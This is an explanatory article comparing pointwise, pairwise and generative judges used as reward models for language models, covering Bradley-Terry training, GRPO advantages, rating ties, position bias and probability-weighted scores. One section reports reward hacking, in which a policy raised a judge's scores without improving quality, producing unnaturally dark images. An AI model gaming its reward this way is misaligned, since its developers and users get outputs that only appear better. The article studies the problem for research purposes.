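# Pointwise scores, pairwise comparisons and generative reward models: how finely they separate responses and how easily they are gamed

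## How a judgement of quality becomes a reward

A large language model learns some of its behaviour by trial and error. It writes several responses to a prompt, something scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. For arithmetic or code, a program can do the scoring by checking the answer or running the tests. No program can check whether an explanation is clear or a story is good, so developers give that job to a second model, called the judge. The model in training is called the policy. Lambert (2025) describes the usual pipeline in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. People compare pairs of responses, a judge learns to predict their choices, and the policy trains on the judge's verdicts. Increasingly, language models make the comparisons too.

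The scheme works only if the judge can tell responses apart and is hard to fool. Discriminability is how reliably a judge ranks responses to the same prompt that differ in quality. Both properties may depend on which of several forms the judge's verdict takes.

Suppose the prompt is "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue" and the policy has written four responses. Response A is correct and clear. B is also correct but slightly clumsier. C is correct but far too technical for a child, and D claims that the sky reflects the sea. A scalar reward model, which is a language model with a numeric output attached, receives the prompt and one response and returns a real number. It might give the four responses 2.3, 2.1, 0.4 and −1.7 (all the numbers in this example are invented). An ordinary language model instructed to rate responses from 1 to 10 receives the same input and prints a numeral.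 Its ratings might be 8, 8, 6 and 2. A pairwise judge receives the prompt with two of the responses and names the better one. Four responses make six pairs, and a good judge would prefer A in three comparisons, B in two, C in one and D in none. Some judges write a critique before printing their number or choice, for instance that B skips a step in explaining how air scatters light.

### One response or two, at once or after reasoning

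The usual labels for these judges are "pointwise", "pairwise" and "generative". The first two describe how many responses the judge receives in a single call. "Generative" means that the judge writes out its reasoning before answering, so a generative judge can also be pointwise or pairwise.

The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) defines a pointwise judge as a function from a prompt and one response to a score, and a pairwise judge as a function from a prompt and two responses to the preferred response. Either kind can reason in writing before giving its verdict. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) built judges for all four combinations by fine-tuning models from the open-weight Qwen3 family either to score one response from 0 to 9 or to pick the better of two, with and without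 written reasoning beforehand.

A generative reward model is a language model that gives its judgement as text, with or without a critique. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained two kinds of generative judge for creative writing. Their Thinking judges reason about both stories before choosing, while their Answer-Only judges print only A or B. The technical report *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a generative judge used to train a released model. Given a conversation and two candidate replies, it reasons through the strengths and weaknesses of each reply, then prints a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 for each and a ranking from 1 (the first is far superior) to 6 (the second is far superior).

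| | Answers at once | Reasons in writing first |
|---|---|---|
| **Receives one response** | The standard scalar reward model in Lambert's textbook | The reasoning judge of Liu, Yu and colleagues that prints a score from 0 to 9 |
| **Receives two responses** | The Answer-Only judge of Raychev and colleagues | The judge in *Nemotron 3 Nano* |

Judges also differ in how they produce a verdict. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) separates judges that use a numeric head from those that generate text, and finds each kind among both pointwise and pairwise judges. Some hybrids write a critique and then pass it to a numeric head. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls these semi-scalar.

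That last paper calls its own judge, DeepSeek-GRM, "pointwise" because it gives every response its own score from 1 to 10. But the judge can read several responses in the same call, so the score of one may depend on the others. Strictly, pointwise scoring means scoring a response without seeing any other response. Pairwise comparison means seeing two responses to the same prompt and saying which is better, sometimes with a tie allowed. By that standard, DeepSeek-GRM is pointwise only when it receives a single response, and the *Nemotron 3 Nano* judge is a comparison judge even though it reports numbers.

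### From pairs to a score: the Bradley-Terry model

Scalar reward models cause confusion of their own, because they learn from pairs and then work on single responses.

To build one, developers take a language model and add a small linear layer that turns its internal state at the last token into a single number, r. The training data consist of prompts, each with a response that someone chose and a response that they rejected. What connects the pairs to the numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of contests in which each contestant has a hidden strength:

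P(a beats b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

With the invented scores above, A leads B by 0.2, and the model gives A a 55% chance of being the preferred response. A leads D by 4.0, which makes the chance 98%. Training adjusts the weights so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. For each pair it minimises the loss

L = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

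If the annotator preferred A to D, the loss is about 0.02, and the model has almost nothing left to learn from the pair. For A and B, the loss is 0.60 if the annotator preferred A and 0.80 if the annotator preferred B. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to the gap between two scores equals the probability that the model gave to the wrong outcome, so training concentrates on pairs that the model orders wrongly or only just orders correctly.

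*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of quality. Adding 5 to every score changes none of the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between scores. Since both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, even adding a different amount for each prompt leaves the loss unchanged. The training data never compares responses to different prompts, so an explanation of the sky and a piece of tax advice that both score 2.3 need not be equally good.

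The scalar reward model needs pairs only during training. After that, it takes a prompt and a single response and returns one number, which makes it a pointwise judge in the table's terms.

That number differs from a rating that a prompted judge prints. In one set-up in *Voting with the Graph* (2025), a language model rates each response separately from 1 to 10, and a script extracts the numeral from the text and uses it as the reward, or enters a 5 if it finds no valid numeral. The scale has fixed ends and the prompt can define its points, neither of which is true of a scalar reward model. But the judge has only a few values to choose from, which is one reason A and B can both get an 8. A scalar reward model will nearly always give them different scores, though a gap of 0.001 may be noise. It will also return the same number each time it receives the same response, as Liu, Wang and colleagues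 point out, whereas a judge that writes its verdict can print an 8 on one run and a 7 on the next.

### What the verdict is for

Developers put verdicts to work in many ways, and two of them matter most for comparing judges.

The simpler one is best-of-n selection. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, and the user gets the one that the judge rates highest. The policy does not change. With the four responses about the sky, the scalar reward model selects A, and so does the pairwise judge, since A wins all its comparisons. The judge that printed 8, 8, 6 and 2 leaves two responses tied for first place, so the choice between them has to be arbitrary.

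The other use does change the policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the policy samples a group of responses (64 of them in that paper), and the judge gives each response i a reward r_i. The algorithm then computes an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the group. A positive advantage makes every token of that response more likely in future, and a negative one makes every token less likely. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, needed an extra network of about the policy's own size to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average for that purpose. *DeepSeekMath* remarks that this suits reward models well, since they too learn from comparisons between answers to the same question.

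A pairwise judge produces no r_i, so someone has to construct one. The commonest construction is the win-rate reward, the share of the other responses in its group that a response beats:

w_i = (number of responses in the group that response i beats) / (G − 1)

where G is the size of the group. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, put this quantity into the advantage formula in place of r_i to train an image generator, and Liu, Yu and colleagues did the same for text. Every comparison without a tie has exactly one winner, so the average win rate in a group is always one half. (Liu, Yu and colleagues give the average as zero, which is true only after GRPO has subtracted the mean.) This has an odd practical effect: the policy can improve throughout training while its average reward stays where it was. To see any progress, Liu, Yu and colleagues had to compare the policy's responses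 with those of a fixed opponent, OpenAI's GPT-4o.

For the four responses about the sky, the three kinds of reward lead to these advantages:

| Response | Scalar score | Advantage | Printed rating | Advantage | Win rate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.3 | 0.95 | 8 | 0.82 | 1 | 1.34 |
| B | 2.1 | 0.82 | 8 | 0.82 | 2/3 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.4 | −0.23 | 6 | 0 | 1/3 | −0.45 |
| D | −1.7 | −1.54 | 2 | −1.63 | 0 | −1.34 |

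Both uses depend only on differences between responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to all four scalar scores leaves A the highest, so best-of-n selection still picks it. The group mean also rises by 5, so each response's distance from the mean and its advantage stay the same. A judge's accuracy about which prompts tend to get good answers therefore doesn't help. *RePO* (2025) notes that when every response in a group receives the same reward, the advantages are all zero. Such a group has no effect on training. Lambert describes a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In that variant, the size of the gaps between scores affects the update, but a constant added to every score still cancels.

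Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argues that a reward model can stretch or squeeze the true reward and still be useful for optimisation, as long as it preserves the ranking. This is exactly right for best-of-n selection but slightly too permissive for GRPO, where the gaps between scores also matter. The scalar scores and the win rates in the table rank the four responses identically, yet B's advantage is 0.82 under the scalar scores and 0.45 under the win rates. The scalar scores for A and B are nearly equal, so training pushes the policy towards both. The win rates are evenly spaced however close the responses are in quality, so training pushes the policy towards A about three times as hard as towards B. Which is better depends on whether A and B really are that close in quality.

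### Reward hacking and position bias

A judge only approximates quality, and a policy that trains against it for long enough tends to produce outputs that the judge overrates. Reward hacking means raising the judge's verdict without raising the quality it is supposed to measure. When Wang and colleagues trained an image generator against a pointwise judge called UnifiedReward, the scores climbed steadily while the pictures grew unnaturally dark. The advantage formula can't prevent this, because if darker pictures score slightly higher than others in their group, they get a positive advantage just as better pictures would.

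Position bias is a tendency to prefer a response because of where it appears in the comparison. In tests for visual generation, *Think Before You Score* (2026) found that Qwen3.5-9B gave inconsistent verdicts on 54.7% of pairs when the two candidates swapped places. Average accuracy can hide this problem. A judge is right in one order and wrong in the other on each inconsistent pair, so the pair counts as half correct. A judge with that rate of inconsistency could still reach about 73% accuracy if it got all the remaining pairs right.

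The usual remedy for order bias is to ask the judge twice, reversing the order of the responses. Raychev and colleagues discard a pair when the two verdicts cancel out, and *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) treats the pair as a tie and leaves both responses out of the update. This keeps contradictory rewards away from the policy, but it doubles the number of calls, and the judge has failed to separate the responses in every discarded pair. A judge that receives one response at a time cannot have this bias. DeepSeek-GRM is labelled "pointwise" but can receive several responses together, so Liu, Wang and colleagues shuffle them before each sample.

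## How numeric ratings lose differences between responses

Scoring one response at a time rules out position bias but produces many ties, like the two 8s in the example about the sky. Judges could avoid such ties on a scale of whole numbers from 0 to 100, for example by giving response A an 84 and response B an 81, but in practice they leave most of those numbers unused.

### A few favourite numbers

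Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 rate news summaries from 1 to 100, and collected 64,000 ratings. Most ratings fell between 70 and 100, and very few were below 60. Within the top range, the models gave round numbers such as 90 and 95 far more often than 92. *CBEval* (2024) found a similar pattern lower on the scale. When a model graded 1,000 student essays from 1 to 100, it tended to give multiples of five, and its most common grade was 65. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) treats this as a general bias of language-model judges, which give certain scores often whatever the input. A score of 85 may therefore reflect this bias as much as it reflects the response.

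The finer scale didn't track quality much better either. Stureborg and colleagues compared GPT-4's ratings with those of human experts using Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings that is 1 when they match and around 0 when they are unrelated. Averaged over four qualities such as coherence and relevance, tau was 0.34 on a scale of 1 to 5, 0.43 on a scale of 1 to 10 and 0.38 on a scale of 1 to 100. Ten grades beat five, but a hundred lost part of the gain. (Coherence was an exception, where the hundred-point scale did slightly better than the ten-point one.)

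*Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) describes a result from ELITR-Bench, a 2024 benchmark for meeting assistants. GPT-4 scored answers out of 10, but when the researchers compared its scores with human scores, they found only three distinct groups: 1 to 2, 3 to 5, and 6 to 10. An answer that GPT-4 scored 9 was therefore not reliably better than one it scored 7.

### Crowding near the top

Ties become common when a judge gives most responses the same one or two scores. Having few values would matter less if judges spread their scores evenly. A judge that used 20 values equally often, and chose among them independently for each response, would tie on only one pair in 20.

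Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, examined the ratings GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, gave to 480 responses on a scale from 0 to 1. Of these ratings, 61.0% were exactly 0.85 and 86.3% were 0.85 or higher. GPT-5, a much stronger model, rated only 47.9% of the same responses 0.85 or higher. Because 61% of GPT-4.1-nano's ratings share a single value, two responses drawn at random will tie at least 37% of the time (0.61 squared).

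Scores crowd together even when one response is known to be preferable. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), several judges separately rated both responses in pairs where GPT-4's preference was known. The preferred responses nearly always received high scores, often above 8 out of 10, and the rejected ones scored only slightly lower. On a scale of 1 to 5, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored the preferred response higher in 50.1% of pairs, and InternLM2.5 20B did so in 16.9%. Ties count as failures in this measure, so a judge could be right every time it gave two responses different scores and still end up near 50%. Llama's 50.1% therefore doesn't mean that it was guessing.

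Scores sometimes bunch in the middle of the scale instead of at the top. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), which concerns clinical scoring, cites several studies in which judges avoided both extremes and gave mostly middle ratings. Two responses that both score 50 are as hard to separate as two that both score 85.

### No second response to compare with

A judge that receives a single response also has to supply its own standard for the rating, and that standard isn't very steady. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* had judges rate each response ten times and found that at least one rating in five differed from the response's most common score. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) varied the scale's width, starting point and step size. These changes affected the scores systematically, and narrow or shifted ranges tended to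 cause some of the largest deviations.

People have a similar difficulty. In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, Miller (1956) reviewed experiments in which people were given one stimulus at a time and identified it by number. Listeners never confused two or three tones of different pitch. With four tones they made occasional mistakes, and with five or more they made many. The limit for pitch was 2.5 bits, or about six tones (n bits can distinguish 2ⁿ alternatives). People could distinguish about five levels of loudness and about four of saltiness, and the average across all the simple stimuli Miller reviewed was about 6.5 categories.

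Giving people more numbers to choose from did not increase the information their answers conveyed. In one experiment, observers judged the position of a mark on a line. Some could answer with any number from 0 to 100, while others could give only the positions that occurred. Both groups conveyed about the same amount of information, 3.25 bits, which is enough to distinguish roughly ten positions. Spacing the stimuli further apart hardly helped either. When people judged pitch, changing the range of pitches by a factor of about 20 barely changed the maximum information they could convey.

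People can identify only a handful of intensities in isolation but can tell many more apart, perhaps hundreds, when they compare them (Johansson and Ulrich, 2025, *A sequential model of two-choice intensity identification*). *Autocorrelation in category judgement* puts the limit for isolated stimuli at about five and finds that people exceed it only when a physical reference divides the range in two. It attributes the limit to the relative nature of judgement, which implies that people lack something to compare the stimulus with. It rejects Miller's comparison with a communication channel of fixed capacity, because a channel's capacity is a rate per unit of time and the experiments measured information per judgement.

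Applying these findings to language models is an analogy. The experiments used tones and salt solutions that differed in one respect, whereas two explanations of the sky can differ in dozens. This matters because Miller reported that listeners could distinguish about 150 categories when tones varied in six ways at once. Listeners also hear the tones in sequence and can remember the last one, while a judge usually rates each response in a separate call. And a model's tendency to give scores of 85 may come from its training text rather than from a perceptual limit. The analogy does predict that a judge that gives two responses the same score when rating them separately will often be able to tell them apart when it receives both.

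### When the prompt explains the score

A judge's scores can also reflect how hard the prompt is more than how good each response is. Some prompts get good answers from almost any model, and others get bad answers from all of them. A judge that picks up on this will seem accurate in any test that pools scores across prompts, so the problem is easy to miss. But best-of-n selection and GRPO depend only on differences between responses to the same prompt, so this accuracy doesn't help them.

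Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, separates the two kinds of variation by writing each score as an average for the prompt plus a deviation for the response:

S(x, i) = μ(x) + ε(x, i)

where x is the prompt and i the response. A reference score, which stands in for true quality, splits in the same way. The overall correlation between judge and reference pools every response to every prompt. The within-prompt correlation uses only the deviations: subtract the prompt's average from each score, for the judge and the reference alike, and correlate what is left.

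Landesberg illustrates the problem with four responses to a prompt whose true qualities are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, best-of-4 selection picks one at random, for an expected quality of about 0.74. A perfect judge would pick the 0.90 response. Suppose a second, harder prompt has responses worth 0.30, 0.10, 0.09 and 0.08, and the judge gives them all the same low score. The judge's scores then have a 0.96 correlation with true quality across the eight responses, even though they don't help choose a response to either prompt.

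Recovery measures that help directly:

recovery = (Q_judge − Q_random) / (Q_best − Q_random)

Here Q_judge is the average quality of the responses that the judge selects, Q_random is the average for a random draw, and Q_best is the average for always selecting the best response. A recovery of 0% means that the judge does no better than a random draw. In Landesberg's example, a judge that tied only the top two responses and put them above the others would average 0.80, a recovery of about 37%. A judge that always chose the response worth 0.70 would have a recovery of −27%, because a random draw has at least a one-in-four chance of picking the response worth 0.90 and so does better on average.

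### What survives in best-of-4 selection

Landesberg measured recovery on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models. Each prompt had four ordinary responses. Two came from Llama 3.3 70B under identical instructions, one from the same model with a different system prompt, and one from a larger Llama model with 405 billion parameters. A fifth, deliberately bad response served as a control. The judge, which the paper identifies as GPT-5, rated each response from 0 to 100.

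The judge used only about 20 distinct values, and 66.5% of pairs tied. Only 16.1% of pairs tied on the reference scores, so most of the judge's ties were between responses with different reference scores. For 99% of prompts, at least two responses shared the top score.

The overall correlation with the reference was 0.47, which Landesberg thinks many teams would accept, but the within-prompt correlation was 0.27. Recovery was 21.0% (95% confidence interval 18.9% to 23.3%). The judge found the best of the four responses 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random draw. Even on the pairs it did separate, it agreed with the reference only 67.6% of the time.

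Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference. The within-prompt correlation of 0.27 therefore contributes 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19), or about 0.06, to the overall correlation of 0.47. The remaining seven eighths comes from agreement about which prompts received good answers. The two correlations should be closer when prompts differ less, and they were on 512 mathematics problems with answers marked right or wrong. Only 30% of the reference variance there lay between prompts, and the correlations were 0.38 overall and 0.30 within prompts, though recovery was still only about 30%.

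Easy comparisons also make a judge look better than it is. Adding the deliberately bad response to the main test raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge had become no better at choosing among the ordinary responses. Sood's data show a small version of the same effect. Among 49 pairs of responses to the same prompt, GPT-4.1-nano's separate ratings tied on 46.9%, and on the other 26 pairs the higher rating went to the better response 84.6% of the time. Eighteen of those 26 pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response, and the judge got all of them right. It got four of the other eight right. Sood takes the 84.6% as a sign that language models are better at comparing responses than at scoring them individually. However, these comparisons were made by subtracting one separate rating from another, so they don't show how well the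 judge chooses when it receives both responses.

### Can a finer scale or a rescaling repair the scores?

To test the effect of coarse scores, Landesberg rounded the judge's ratings to a 20-step scale. On 3,741 prompts, recovery and within-prompt correlation stayed at 20.7% and 0.267, and the tie rate went from 65.1% to 65.2%. Landesberg concludes that coarse quantisation isn't the full story. That may be true, but this test can't show it, because the raw ratings already took only about 20 values and rounding changed almost nothing. The same objection applies to Landesberg's repeats on three other datasets, where rounding left the tie rates unchanged. A fair test would start with much finer scores, such as the average rating weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each one, and then coarsen them.

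A simulation in the paper's appendix comes closer to that. With the amount of noise held fixed, recovery was 57.6% for continuous scores, 57.3% for 100 steps, 54.9% for 20, 51.1% for 10 and 40.8% for 5. Having only 20 possible scores therefore need not do much harm by itself, but it is a more serious problem when both responses get the same score in two thirds of all pairs.

Rescaling the scores afterwards doesn't help. If two responses both have an 85, any function of the score alone gives them the same new score, and any function that preserves order leaves every other ranking as it was. Landesberg tried calibration of this kind on five judges. It raised their overall correlations by 23% on average but lowered recovery by 0.3 percentage points. Adding response length to the calibration broke ties and raised recovery by 2.6 points. But agreement with the reference on separated pairs fell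 by 3.7 points, because length was a poor guide to which response was better.

Repeated rating broke more ties and improved accuracy a little more. On 500 prompts, Landesberg had the judge rate each response five times and took the mean. The share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. In a separate test on 300 prompts, asking the judge to think step by step before scoring lowered accuracy from 39% to 35%.

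### Showing the judge both responses

The human experiments suggested that a second response would help more than a finer scale. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs, getting two verdicts for each. One came from subtracting the two separate ratings, and the other came from a prompt that contained both responses and asked for A, B or a tie.

| | Separate ratings | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
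| Pairs tied | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the reference on untied pairs | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Agreement counting each tie as half right | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery (best of 2) | 21.1% | 61.2% |

Most of the improvement came from the 3,662 pairs that tied in the ratings but differed in reference quality. The comparison judge gave a verdict on 97.9% of these and was right 78.5% of the time. If the ties had meant that the judge couldn't tell the responses apart, it would have been right about half the time. Accuracy over the whole set rose with the gap in reference quality, from 66.3% for the smallest gaps to 94.1% for the largest.

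The 61.2% recovery is somewhat inflated, because the 7,000 pairs include 500 controls that set an ordinary response against a deliberately bad one, and because choosing between two responses is easier than choosing among four. When Landesberg used the available comparisons to choose among four responses, ranking them by wins, recovery rose from 20.7% to 51.3%. But almost none of the prompts had all six comparisons needed to cover every pair of four responses, so Landesberg treats this result as exploratory.

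A stricter test gave the opposite result. For a smaller set of prompts, Landesberg ran all six comparisons and compared the result with four separate ratings by the same judge. The six comparisons used more than twice as many tokens as the ratings, so Landesberg also simulated a version with four comparisons per prompt and the same token budget as the ratings.

| Judge | Four ratings | All six comparisons | Four comparisons, equal tokens |
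|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini (100 prompts) | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 (40 prompts) | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

The ratings recovered more of the possible gain with both judges, even when the comparisons had the larger budget. Landesberg argues that comparison helps only when the individual verdicts are accurate enough for the task. But the samples are very small. For both judges, four comparisons did better than six, and it's hard to see why using a third less evidence would improve the choice. Differences of a few points are probably noise, and the larger ones may be partly noise too.

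### Whose ratings, and whose idea of quality?

In the main study, Landesberg takes the reference scores as given from an earlier project. They aren't human votes, although the prompts came from a site that collects them. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes what appears to be the same data, with the same five sources of responses and 4,961 of the 5,000 prompts. There, GPT-5 supplied the reference scores by rating each response once from 0 to 100, at a setting that lets its ratings vary from run to run. "True quality" in the main study is therefore also a language model's numeric rating, separate from the judge's. Some of the 79% of the gain that the judge failed to recover may be noise in the reference scores, which no judge could have predicted.

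It is also unclear which model produced the ratings in the main study. In the earlier paper, Landesberg and Narayan say they tested GPT-4.1-nano's ratings against GPT-5's, and Sood reports the same arrangement for the public sample of the data. Landesberg names GPT-5 as the judge in the later paper. If that were right, GPT-5's ratings would correlate at only 0.47 with its own ratings of the same responses, while its successor GPT-5.2 reaches 0.87 on a sample of the prompts. GPT-5 would also have recovered 21.0% of the gain in the main study and 79.8% in the strict test, which would be odd. The main ratings most likely came from GPT-4.1-nano, though this is an inference from the two papers. If they did, and GPT-5 made the comparisons for the 7,000 pairs, part of the rise from 21.1% to 61.2% would be due to a stronger judge and not to seeing both responses.

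There is less doubt that judges differ enormously. Landesberg had five models separately rate the responses to a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Pairs tied | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 24.8% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 59.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 57.8% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55.2% | 23.8% |
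| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 60.7% | 18.6% |

All five judges used the same format, so 21% recovery can't be the most that numeric ratings allow. Ties explain only part of the difference between judges. The bottom four tied on similar shares of pairs, yet Claude Sonnet 4 recovered more than twice as much as Llama 3.3 70B, largely because it was right more often when it scored two responses differently (77.7% of the time against 60.4%). GPT-5.2 tied far less than the others, but its lead may be exaggerated, since a model from the same family probably supplied the reference and the two may favor similar responses. Kim and colleagues, who tested many scales and several kinds of task, likewise found that larger and stronger judges generally discriminate better and depend less on the design of the scale.

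Even a fairly good judge may separate responses poorly when they all come from one policy, as they do in GRPO and in most best-of-n selection. In a pilot with 24 prompts, Landesberg drew four responses to each from Llama 3.3 70B, had GPT-4.1-mini rate them and used GPT-5.2's ratings as the reference. The overall correlation was 0.70, but 69.4% of pairs tied and recovery was 2.2%. With so few prompts, the true recovery could be much higher. Still, samples from one policy tend to differ less than responses from different models do, and ratings are most likely to lose small differences.

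## Getting finer distinctions from one-at-a-time scoring

A judge's token probabilities preserve some of the differences between responses that its ratings lose. Before printing a score, the language model assigns a probability to every token it could print next, including every numeral on the scale. A developer who keeps only the printed numeral discards the rest of that distribution.

Suppose a judge rates responses A and B, the two good explanations of the sky, from 1 to 5 with these invented probabilities:

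| Response | Probability of 3 | Probability of 4 | Probability of 5 | Printed score | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 4 | 4.3 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 4 | 3.8 |

The most probable score for both A and B is 4, so the printed scores tie. But the remaining probability leans towards 5 for A and 3 for B. The probability-weighted mean keeps that information by multiplying each score by its probability and adding the results. For A, this is 3 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.60 + 5 × 0.35 = 4.3.

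*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that a judge rating a travel post about Hawaii put 62% of its probability on a score of 3 and 38% on 4. The printed score would be 3, but the probability-weighted mean is 3.38.

### Four repairs and what they cost

The easiest fix is a finer scale, which only requires changing the prompt. A judge scoring out of 100 could give A an 86 and B a 78, but it will often give both an 85 because judges tend to use round numbers.

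The weighted mean adds almost no computation, but the developer needs access to the probabilities. Open-weight models expose all of them, while commercial services may hide them or return only the most probable few. Even Wang, Song and colleagues, who ran open models, collected only the top 20 at each position, too few to cover every score on a 100-point scale. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 letters instead of the numbers 1 to 20, which makes the probabilities easier to extract.

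A developer who can't access the probabilities can estimate the mean by running the judge repeatedly, at a setting that lets its score vary, and averaging the results. DeepSeek-GRM's voting works similarly. With the probabilities in the table, one rating of each response puts A ahead 49.5% of the time, ties them 41% and puts B ahead 9.5%. Averaging ten ratings of each puts A ahead about 96% of the time, but takes ten times as many calls.

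Another method bypasses the score and predicts quality from the model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model reads a response. A small classifier called a probe, usually linear, learns to make this prediction.

| Repair | Main cost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Finer scale | None | Printed text |
| Probability-weighted mean | Almost none | Token probabilities |
| Average of repeated ratings | One call per rating | Printed text |
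| Probe on activations | Labelled examples and training | The model's internals |

### How much the probabilities add

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the mean score with the most probable score for four judges released in 2024, using RewardBench and MT-Bench, two collections of response pairs in which the better response is known. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases, which included both pairwise and pointwise judging. The table shows results for two judges that rated each response separately from 1 to 9, without reasoning first. A tie counts as half right.

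| Judge and benchmark | Accuracy of most probable score | Accuracy of mean | Pairs tied on most probable score | Mean's accuracy on those ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 84.0% | 88.0% | 17% | 72% |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 80.5% | 83.2% | 21% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RewardBench | 72.2% | 79.3% | 35% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MT-Bench | 71.9% | 81.5% | 45% | 71% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from pairs that the most probable score left tied. On the other pairs, the two methods differed in accuracy by at most one percentage point. On the tied pairs, the mean was right well over half the time, so the judges' score distributions often reflected a real difference that the printed score did not show.

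A finer scale did much less for the printed score. When Wang, Zhang and Choi moved from 9 points to 99, GPT-4o's tie rate on RewardBench rose from 17% to 20% and its accuracy fell to 81.7%. Llama's tie rate fell to 24%, but its accuracy barely moved. Round numbers are probably to blame: in a related test on the 99-point scale, GPT-4o gave each multiple of five an average probability of 0.036 and each number next to one only 0.002. Rounding the mean to a whole number worked better. On the 99-point scale it left GPT-4o with ties on 3% of pairs and an accuracy of 86.5%. (GPT-4o's printed scores did gain a point of accuracy from the finer scale when it reasoned in writing first.)

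Written reasoning has a drawback, because it narrows the judge's distribution over scores. Once a judge has written that a response is good but slightly clumsy, it puts most of the probability on the score that fits those words. On RewardBench, with scores rescaled from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's distributions fell from 0.103 without reasoning to 0.039 with it. Llama's accuracy using the mean fell from 79.3% to 72.7%, while GPT-4o's fell by less than a point. Wang, Zhang and Choi tried only one reasoning prompt for each format, so a better prompt might do less harm.

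Kwok and colleagues found gains of a similar size when Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the work of coding agents. Its accuracy at scoring a successful attempt above a failed one rose from 73.1% to 77.5% as they used more of the score distribution. In separate tests, averaging 16 evaluations raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.4%, and combining three criteria reached 78.3%, compared with about 76% for the best single criterion. They note that a finer scale only keeps similar assessments from collapsing into one number and gives the judge no new information about the work. This isn't strictly pointwise scoring, because the judge reads both attempts before scoring them.

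### When ratings contradict comparisons

*TrustJudge* measures how often a judge's separate ratings disagree with its own pairwise verdicts. A pair of responses counts as a conflict in any of these cases:

- The ratings favour one response, and the comparison favours the other or is a tie.
- The ratings tie, and the comparison favours either response.

The conflict ratio is the share of pairs that meet this definition. Wang, Song and colleagues calculated it on about 10,800 pairs. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, printed ratings from 1 to 5 gave a ratio of 23.32%. Their own method uses a 100-point scale, normalises the probabilities of the valid scores so that they add up to one, and takes the mean score, weighted by those probabilities. It lowered the ratio to 14.89%. An older method, modelled on the G-Eval system, skips the normalisation and reached 15.77%, so about nine tenths of the improvement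 comes from using the probabilities at all.

The paper also proves that printing the most probable score can lose information. In its proof, a judge gives one score, say 4, a probability of 1 − ε and another, say 5, a probability of ε, with ε below one half. The most probable score is always 4, but the mean is 4 + ε. The judge therefore prints a 4 for both a response with ε = 0.1 and one with ε = 0.4, although their means are 4.1 and 4.4. The theorem shows that such cases exist, but it doesn't show that the response with the higher mean is better. The mean can also hide differences, since a judge that puts all its probability on 4 has the same mean as one that splits it evenly between 3 and 5.

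The conflict ratio has a related weakness. If two ratings tie but the comparison has a winner, the pair counts as a conflict, and breaking the tie at random would remove that conflict half the time. (If the comparison is also a tie, breaking the tie in the ratings creates a conflict.) Some of the fall from 23.32% to 14.89% could therefore come from fewer ties, even if the extra decimals were only noise.

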